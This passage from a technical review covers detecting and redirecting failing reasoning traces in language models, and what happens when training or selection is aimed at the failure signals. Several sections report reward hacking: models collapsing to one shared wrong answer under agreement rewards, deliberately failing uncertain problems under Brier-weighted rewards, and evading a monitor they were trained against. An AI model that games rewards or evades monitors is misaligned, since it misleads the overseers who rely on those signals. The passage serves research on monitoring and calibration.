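This is consistent with the finding that long traces are more often wrong, because value here means improvement over the fallback. A long trace can be less reliable than a short one yet still improve on automatic rejection by more. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of reasoning from the type of decision that prompts it. The decisions were also synthetic, and the team didn't detect an effect of the deadline for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well without reasoning.

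On a shared server, each trace also slows down the others. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on a single GPU, sending it either 8 or 56 requests at once. With 56, the server produced three times as much text in total, but it generated each reasoning answer at about half the speed, and the share that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. That deadline left time for roughly 1,500 tokens per answer with 8 requests and 600 with 56. Stopping a failing trace could therefore help other traces finish on time, a benefit that a count of saved tokens doesn't include.

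## Redirecting a failing trace instead of dropping it

An alarm doesn't have to end the trace. The operator can also try to rescue it, in one of four ways:

- ask the model to revise what it has written
- cut the trace back to an earlier prefix and let the model continue from there
- tell the model to follow a different procedure
- change the model's hidden states while it writes

The right action depends on why the trace is failing. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which studies coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions using the same number of attempts for each.

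In a capability gap, going back rarely helps because even rollouts from the bare problem almost always fail. Only a different procedure is likely to work. In a mid-trace failure, the model has to return to a prefix from before the continuation value dropped. In the pen trace, going back from step 4 to step 2 raises that value from 0.1 to 0.7. In a near miss, resampling the last few steps or asking for a revision may be enough. Editing the hidden states could help with any of the three types if the states contain a solution that the model isn't using. The operator usually has to guess the type of failure, because identifying it requires rollouts.

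### Rescues and disruptions

Every intervention rescues some traces and ruins others. Let $p$ be the share of traces that would fail if left alone, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Vasudev and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d,\qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

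If an intervention rescues 5 of 40 failing runs and ruins 15 of 60 successful ones, $r$ is 0.125 and $d$ is 0.25. At these rates, it rescues more runs than it ruins only when more than two thirds of runs would fail without it.

The table shows success rates on the HotpotQA question-answering benchmark for the version of the system that undoes an agent's last action when the critic predicts a failure. With a perfect forecast, the system would interrupt only runs that would otherwise fail. The last column shows the success rate when each agent gets two attempts and a correct one is always picked if there is one.

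| Agent | Left alone | Critic decides | Perfect forecast | Best of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to an interruption matters more than the accuracy of the forecast. The table only partly supports this, because a perfect forecast would have turned every loss into a gain. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on steps from 21 tasks, but that accuracy doesn't seem to have carried over to choosing when to interrupt. In a separate comparison, Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 51% when the critic chose when to interrupt and 49% when interruptions came at random steps at the same rate.

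Even with a perfect forecast, interrupting Qwen-3-8B's failing runs rescues only 18% of them, while a plain second attempt solves 26%. For MiniMax-M2.1, the figures are 11% and 31%. A second attempt is therefore the better choice for an operator who can check answers.

Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded at once. The agent often abandoned a correct answer and switched to an unnecessary search, which set off further interruptions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend waiting at least two steps, but waiting isn't enough by itself. When they allowed interruptions only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B still did worse than without interruptions (53%).

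Intervention did help a little on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agents fail 84% to 94% of the time. At best, it raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot on 50 tasks had predicted a gain. Its recovery rate of about 12% and disruption rate of about 56% implied that intervention helps when more than 82% of tasks fail, and 89% failed in the pilot. Pilots like this take little compute, but their estimates are rough. At a success rate of 11%, one pass through 50 tasks gives only five or six successes from which to estimate the disruption rate.

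### Going back to an earlier prefix

Recovery tends to be easier from an early prefix. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, for example, Jeon, Cho and colleagues ran 16 rollouts from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes of failed Qwen3-4B traces and found that continuation value fell sharply along the traces.

The token limit may explain part of that fall. Each trace was limited to 8,192 tokens, including the prefix, so a rollout from a late prefix may fail because it runs out of tokens before it finishes. The same model's traces averaged about 7,700 tokens on the AIME 2024 problems, so many must have hit the limit.

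Their system, UPTURN, works on finished traces. A small network picks a paragraph break, and the system discards everything after it and gives the model a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." Even an empty user message raised accuracy, but the same kind of instruction hardly helped when the team inserted it into the model's own text.

Across four models and six maths benchmarks, generating 16 traces and correcting each flagged one once gave an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 37.1% for 32 ordinary traces. The forecast contributed almost nothing to this gain, since correcting every trace gave 55.2% and correcting exactly the wrong ones gave 55.9%. These figures imply that a correction rescues about 30% of wrong traces and ruins about 2% of right ones. By the formula above, correcting every trace raises accuracy whenever more than about 6% of traces would fail.

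That favourable balance probably depends on the tight token limit. When Jeon and colleagues raised the limit to about 24,000 tokens, the advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models, though a distilled DeepSeek model kept a gain of 7 points. The method seems to work mainly by getting unfinished traces to reach an answer.

GUARD, the system that Zhu and colleagues built on their finding that failures start early, intervenes while the model is still writing:

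1. At the first token after a paragraph break, it compares the entropy with all earlier entropies in the trace. If the new value is above the 90th percentile, it pauses the model.
2. It generates three continuations of 200 tokens. One is the model's normal continuation, one opens with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:".
3. It keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discards the others.
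4. Once the trace has used 80% of its 10,000 tokens, it stops branching. The next time the model is about to write "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning instead.

Average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 36.2% to 45.0% for a 1.5B model, from 51.3% to 59.8% for a 7B model, and from 61.8% to 71.3% for a 32B model. The traces were 11% to 14% longer.

Most of the gain depends on step 4, which makes the model answer before it runs out of tokens. Without it, the 7B model reached 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the plain model. The early branches matter too, since removing any one of them lowered the score by 2.7 to 5.5 points. Choosing by entropy favours the continuation the model is most confident in, which may be wrong.

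### Rejecting a step before it enters the trace

In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) check each step before the model builds on it. The model writes a candidate step of up to 2,048 tokens, then scores it with a small set of extra weights switched on. If the score is too low, the system discards the step and samples another from the same prefix. It allows up to 8 candidates per position and 12 rejections per trace.

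If a trace has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of ruining it, the chance that none does is 60%. If the system rejects half of the bad steps and resamples them, this rises to 77%. Wrongly rejecting a good step mostly just wastes tokens, because the replacement comes from the same prefix and is on average about as good as any other step there.

The hard part is labelling the steps. In one trace the continuation value fell by an average of only 0.05 per step, and detecting a change that small would take about 1,600 rollouts per prefix. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare each prefix with the bare problem. They label as bad the first step at which the continuation value has clearly fallen by a set fraction, and they leave out all later steps because those inherit the damage. They also train the scorer to rank candidates from the same prefix, so it can't do well just by recognizing hard problems.

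The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | Single trace | Random rejection | Learned rejection | Vote among 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

Learned rejection used 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as a single trace, and the vote used 7 to 8 times as many. These results are some of the best evidence that a signal about the attempt can improve the answer. Without the same-prefix ranking, Qwen3-14B reached only 58.5%. When the team also labelled the later, damaged steps as bad, it reached 57.1% and used more tokens.

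Random rejection left the average over the three models almost unchanged (45.4% before, 45.2% after), as expected if it only redraws steps. But randomly interrupting Qwen-3-8B in the agent experiment lowered its success rate by 8 points, so interrupting an agent seems to do some harm beyond replacing one action with another. The warning that comes with each interruption doesn't obviously cause this harm, because undoing actions without the warning gave nearly the same success rate (53.7%, compared with 54.7% with it).

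In one example with 27 alternative openings to a solution, the median continuation value was 0.94 and only two openings were at or below 0.5, so rejecting a bad opening and redrawing once would usually have been enough. Rejection can't help much when the model lacks the ability to solve the problem, because nearly every redraw would be as bad as the original.

### Asking for a revision

When a model revises a solution, the mistake stays in its context. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan and colleagues tested whether their probe could identify when a model should revise. Revising every solution lowered accuracy from 60% to 57% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 67% for the 7B version. Even revising only the solutions known to be wrong raised each model's accuracy by just 1 percentage point.

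For the 3B model, these figures imply that revision corrected about 1 in 40 wrong solutions and made about 4 in 60 right ones wrong. Revision would therefore raise accuracy only if more than roughly 73% of solutions were wrong. A better probe would keep right solutions from being made wrong, but it could raise accuracy by at most 1 percentage point.

UPTURN's corrections rescued far more traces, but the two experiments differ in more than the wording of the request. UPTURN also removes the later part of the trace before asking the model to continue, and many of its failures were unfinished traces.

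### Editing the hidden states

If a probe finds a direction in the hidden states that goes with errors, removing that direction might remove the errors. Yuan and colleagues tried this by changing each hidden state $h$ to

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. With $\alpha=1$, the edit removes everything along the probe's direction. Larger values push the state the opposite way. The best of five strengths raised accuracy by 3 points for the 3B model and 4 points for the 7B model, which could easily be chance. The strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.

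They then took problems that the model sometimes solves and patched hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt. Patching means overwriting a hidden state, wholly or partly, with one from another run.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with the correct trace's states | 35% | 33% |
| Mix in 30% of the correct trace's states | 52% | 20% |
| Mix in 50% of the correct trace's states | 0% | 7% |
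| Subtract the error direction, $\alpha=0.5$ | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, $\alpha=2$ | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal, but their experiments show only that these edits don't work as repairs. An even mixture did worse than a full replacement, which suggests that mixing states from two different texts produces something the model can't use, whatever role the error signal plays. The paper also doesn't discuss the rise from 33% to 47% in the last two rows, though this is weak evidence of a benefit. The percentages in that column are consistent with a test of just 15 problems, which would make the rise a difference of two problems.

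*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B solve grade-school maths problems step by step and saved the hidden states. They then asked for the answer without any steps and replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with one of the saved states. For over 99% of problems, at least one of these replacements led to the right answer. For Llama, that includes all but six of the roughly 200 problems it had got wrong when reasoning step by step.

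The two studies measure very different things.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Mehrafarin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the state | A correct trace | Any token of one trace, right or wrong |
| Where it goes | Another attempt at reasoning | The end of a prompt that asks for the answer only |
| Number of tries | A few fixed settings | Every token at about half the layers |
| What counts as success | The share of answers that are right | At least one patch gives the known answer |

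Llama's reasoning on these problems averages about 180 tokens, so the last two rows of the table correspond to nearly 3,000 tries per problem. If each try had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would work 95% of the time. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the states matters by replacing the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% of those patches still worked. But that is a high rate for random vectors, and with thousands of tries they might recover most of the problems too.

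Many successful patches also seem to start a new attempt more than they supply a stored solution. When a patch made Llama write out full reasoning despite the instruction not to, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the patch produced only a final answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, which is consistent with patches often restarting the reasoning.

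A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, helps explain the contrast with Yuan and colleagues. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas computed a direction by averaging the hidden states that had led to the right answer and subtracting half the average of those that hadn't. Turning the prompt's last hidden state in this direction raised Llama's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step reasoning. But computing each direction required knowing the answer to that question. A direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46%, and using a trained model to predict the direction from the prompt worked no better than leaving the hidden state unchanged.

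Yuan and colleagues also used a single direction for all problems, and it failed in both studies. On true-or-false and multiple-choice tasks, a direction built from the known answer may simply encode that answer. An operator, who doesn't know the answer, can't currently use any of these edits to correct a failing trace.

### Changing the procedure

Some failures come from using the wrong method, and a prompt can get the model to use a better one. When Sourav and Balwani gave Llama 3 70B formulas that no assignment satisfies, it typically proposed an assignment, checked it carelessly and declared the formula satisfiable. They wrote a prompt that told it to split the problem into cases, work out what each case forces, look for contradictions, and call a formula satisfiable only after checking a complete assignment. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85%, and the prompt corrected 84.6% of the false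 claims.

They also designed a generic retry, which asks for another careful attempt without naming a method, to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of trying again. If a retry were just an independent attempt with the original 13.3% chance of success, it would correct only about 13% of the errors. A gain of 72 points is far too large to come from independent retries. The gain also shows that an apparent capability gap can be specific to one method.

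The prompt might still mislead the model on satisfiable formulas, because it makes the model search for contradictions and requires more evidence for one answer than for the other. A model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100% on a test of only unsatisfiable formulas, but 50% on an even mix of the two kinds. To beat that model on the even mix, the prompted model would need to solve more than 15% of the satisfiable formulas. Without the prompt, Llama 3 70B solved 53% of satisfiable formulas at the difficulty levels chosen for it, so the prompt could considerably lower its accuracy on them.

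Checking the answer is a better way to decide when to use the prompt than relying on an early alarm, because these errors showed almost no sign before the answer. A program can test a proposed assignment almost instantly, so an operator can accept every assignment that satisfies the formula and use the prompt only when one fails. The new prompt is then never used on satisfiable formulas that the model already solves.

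## What happens when models are trained or selected on the signal

Besides redirecting traces, an operator with a good warning signal may also want to use it to choose which of many answers to return, or to train the next version of the model. Both uses favour traces with low risk scores, but a trace can get a low score and still be wrong. As the operator selects or trains more strongly for low scores, the signal misses a larger share of the remaining errors.

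### Four levels of pressure

Suppose a model's traces on some equally hard problems fall into three groups, and the monitor uses the model's confidence as its signal.

| Kind of trace | Share of traces | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 0.80 |
| Hesitant error | 35% | 0.50 |
| Confident error | 5% | 0.95 |

Confidence is a good signal of errors here. Of every 40 errors, 35 have lower confidence than a correct trace, so the AUROC is 0.875. The AUROC stays at that level if the operator only monitors confidence, without training or selecting models on it.

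An operator who samples $n$ traces and returns the most confident one gets a right answer only if at least one trace is right and none is a confident error. The probability of this is $0.95^n-0.35^n$.

| Traces sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a right answer | 60% | 78% | 80% | 44% | 4% |
| Returns a confident error | 5% | 10% | 19% | 56% | 96% |

Picking the most confident trace helps when there are only a few to choose from. A large sample, such as 64 traces, almost always contains a confident error, and this rule selects it. A majority vote over the same 64 traces would usually be right.

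Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared similar rules on 636 problems that Qwen3-1.7B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They used each rule to choose one of the model's own answers, treated it as correct, and graded all the model's responses against it. Choosing the answer with the most concentrated token probabilities misgraded 23.3% of the responses, compared with 7.5% for the most common answer and 18.9% for the answer of a randomly chosen response. This shows that confidence can be a poor way to choose, but it doesn't show the decline in the table, because they didn't vary the number of samples.

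Fine-tuning a model on traces filtered by confidence can make it more accurate but make its confidence a worse predictor of errors. Suppose the operator keeps only traces with confidence above 0.7, and 60 of every 65 of these are right. A model that reproduced this mix would be 92% accurate instead of 60%. But all its remaining errors would be confident ones, and AUROC would fall from 0.875 to 0, meaning that every wrong trace would get a higher confidence score than every right one.

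Using the signal as a reward puts the most optimization pressure on it. Reinforcement learning repeatedly raises the probability of high-scoring traces, so the trained model's traces can move far from the original model's mix. If confidence were the only reward in the example, the policy with the highest reward would be to write a confident error every time.

### Overconfidence from training on right answers

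A signal can also deteriorate when nobody optimizes it. Many reasoning models learn from rewards for correct final answers. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model writes a group of traces for each problem and a program gives each trace a reward $r_i$. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each trace according to its advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation.

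*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can make a model overconfident. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct traces, so a model that always writes the same correct trace scores as well as one that divides its probability among twenty correct traces. Nothing in the objective preserves uncertainty. The paper claims that every optimum puts all the probability on one trace, but dividing it among several correct traces is also optimal. A model that has learned to concentrate its probability on one trace may do nearly the same on a new problem, even if that trace is wrong.

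They trained Qwen3-8B this way, with its long reasoning mode switched off. On the AIME 2024 problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. These are the averages for confidence based on token probabilities over five sets of maths problems:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence (PCE) | 0.312 | 0.362 |
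| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

PCE counts only the groups of forecasts in which confidence exceeds accuracy. By the paper's formula it can't be larger than ECE, but the reported PCE is larger, so it is probably an average over the overconfident groups alone. Overall calibration improved because the model got more answers right. The confidence the model stated in words became less overconfident (PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363), but its AUROC dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. Training on right answers made both kinds of confidence worse at ranking answers, but only the token probabilities became more overconfident.

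### Agreement as the reward

Agreement among a model's samples is a tempting reward because it requires no answer key. The model writes several traces for a problem, and each trace that reaches the most common answer gets a reward of 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, training with this reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

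Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems, then tested it on the same problems. Agreement quickly reached its limit, and accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1%, levelling off around step 125. Training with the true answers raised accuracy to 62.7%, though some of that is probably memorization, since the model was trained on the test problems with their answers.

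Longer training can make the model much less accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the agreement reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on new problems collapsed. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp drops in accuracy on three Qwen models.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that at step 846 of training on science problems, the model correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. On a mechanics problem, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every sample agreed, so every sample got the full reward. A monitor based on agreement would rate these answers as certain to be right.

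Wilson and colleagues show why training on agreement can still work for a while. Each training step adds up the updates from many problems. If the updates from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of problems, while the component shared by the updates from correct votes grows in proportion to that number. With hundreds of problems per step, the errors largely cancel.

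They tested this by measuring the cosine between the average update from each reward and the average update from the true answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction.

| Reward | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common answer | 1.00 |
| True grades, 20% flipped at random | 1.01 |
| True grades, 20% flipped according to length | 0.29 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.90 |

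(Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.) Flipping a fifth of the grades at random did no harm, but flipping the same share by a rule that applied to every problem nearly destroyed the training signal. Confidence has a similar weakness, because rewarding it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

The collapses don't contradict this result, because "answer 0 to everything" is an error shared by every problem and so doesn't cancel. Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20 steps of training for one model. In those steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on a set of maths problems rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with the agreement reward, but to 84.5% with true answers. Consensus comes with "no independent guarantee of correctness" (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026).

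### Scoring confidence against the true outcome

The obvious remedy is to bring the true outcome back in. Let the model state a confidence $c$ along with its answer, and let its reward be the negative Brier score, $-(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward splits into the same two parts as the Brier score of a failure forecast, with the signs reversed:

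$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]=-(c-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The expected reward is highest when $c=p$, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. With the reward $-|c-y|$ instead, the expected reward is $-p+(2p-1)c$, so a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming certainty ($c=1$).

The Brier reward, though, also gives a perfect score to a model that always answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0. If a model is right with probability $p$ and states $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0 at both $p=1$ and $p=0$. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in practice. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

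Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer can close the loophole. If the Brier score has weight $k$, an honest model expects

$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k=1$ this is $p^2$, which always increases with the chance of being right. With $k=2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. The model then does better by deliberately failing any problem it would probably get wrong. The table shows accuracy on questions from which the team had sometimes removed the relevant sources.

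| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers plus Brier, $k=1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers plus Brier, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With $k=2$, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. The same reward did no harm on one set of maths problems but cut accuracy to almost zero on another, so training doesn't always lead the model to exploit the loophole.

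### Where such training worked and where it stalled

Even with $k=1$, the combined reward may lower accuracy somewhat. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%, although the average drop across their five benchmarks was only 0.9 points compared with a model that also stated its confidence but was rewarded only for right answers. Their own method rewards the reasoning tokens for a right answer and the confidence tokens for a good estimate, so no token is rewarded for both. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128.

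*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide whether to answer. The user's prompt includes a target $t$, such as 0.9, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right, $p$, is higher than $t$. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. The expected reward for answering is $(p-t)/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p>t$.

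An earlier team tried this reward and got a model that ignored the target. He et al. trace the failure to the division by $s$ in GRPO. If half a group answers wrongly and half declines, the rewards are −1 and 0 at a target of 0.5, and −9 and 0 at a target of 0.9. After the division, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Only groups that also contain right answers avoid this, and such groups were rare.

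A 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the target when it was trained without the division and with a schedule that gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still short of the 90% that the highest target requires.

These experiments all concern confidence in a finished answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closer to early warning by training tool-using agents to forecast at every step whether the whole run will succeed. The reward includes a Brier term based on the run's final outcome. On ALFWorld, four versions of this reward lowered the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter agent from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while its success rate stayed near 20%. Much of the improvement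 in ECE comes from the agent learning that success is rare, since its average stated confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

The agent also got better at ranking runs over their first three steps, with pooled AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But within-problem AUROC showed no detectable change (0.61 before, 0.59 to 0.66 after), so the agent mainly learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. In TextWorld, a text adventure, within-problem AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13). This is modest evidence, from a single training run, that training can improve a forecast about the attempt itself.

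Another approach trains the model to report a confidence it already has. *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's confidence in its trial answers at many points in each trace, then fine-tuned the model to state the measured value, using 600 maths problems and no answer key. The training objective covered only the stated value, so it didn't directly reward higher confidence or shorter traces.

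The four models nevertheless used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average on maths, science and coding problems, with no significant change in accuracy. Shuffling the confidence labels among the training examples removed the effect, so the effect depends on the labels matching their examples. Training on whether the trial answer was right worked less well, lowering token use by 3% on one model and raising it by 6% on another. It is unclear why learning to state confidence shortens traces. The method doesn't make the confidence more accurate, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer learns to report high confidence.

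### How exposed each signal is

Wording is the easiest signal to lose, because a model can stop writing "wait" and still make the same mistakes. In some cases the written reasoning disappears altogether. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model to combine given numbers into a target number, rewarding it only for right answers. At some points in training it wrote only the final equation, so a monitor that relies on wording would have had no reasoning to check.

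Ordinary training can make token probabilities worse predictors of success because it tends to concentrate them. Hathidara's experiments on recorded agent runs are the clearest example. Before training, the average entropy of the agent's tokens predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did in all three environments. Training cut this entropy about sixfold, although entropy was not part of the reward. Afterwards, entropy's AUROC was 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in a simulated web shop, so the agent's token predictions tended to be more certain in runs that failed.

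There is much less evidence about hidden states. Ma and colleagues conclude that training on right answers distorts a model's internal representation, because a classifier trained afterwards predicted correctness poorly. But that classifier used token statistics, so its poor performance is little evidence about hidden states. Any training that changes a model's weights can also change its hidden states, and that alone may stop a probe trained beforehand from working.

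*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe's score to reward a model for writing useful practice tasks. The probe reads the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model, so training can't shift the states it reads. A failure monitor could likewise pass each new trace through a frozen copy, though this would require running a second model. The trained model could still learn to write text that the probe misjudges. Research has found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to avoid detection without behaving better.

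The experiment closest to training on an early-warning signal also comes from Gai and colleagues. They had found more reasoning flaws in traces where the model settles on an answer early. During training, they interrupted each trace at six points and measured the share of trial answers that were right at each one. The reward favoured traces in which this share started low and rose. On the harder version of the number puzzle, accuracy went from 19.1% to 61.1%, and the share of traces with flaws fell from 93.5% to 45.5%.

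Some of that gain comes from credit for partial progress in wrong traces, but applying the reward only to right traces still raised accuracy by 24 points. The team didn't report whether early commitment still predicts flaws in the trained model. The reward also favors wrong early trial answers, even when the model could answer correctly at once. If the model learned to give such answers, they would be less useful for deciding when to stop.

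None of these studies trains a model against a probe for early failure and then checks whether the probe still works, so that question remains open. A direct test would include the probe's score in the reward, then measure the within-problem AUROC of both the old probe and a new one trained on the new hidden states. If only the old probe failed, retraining it after each update would be enough. If both failed, that kind of probe could no longer detect the signal.
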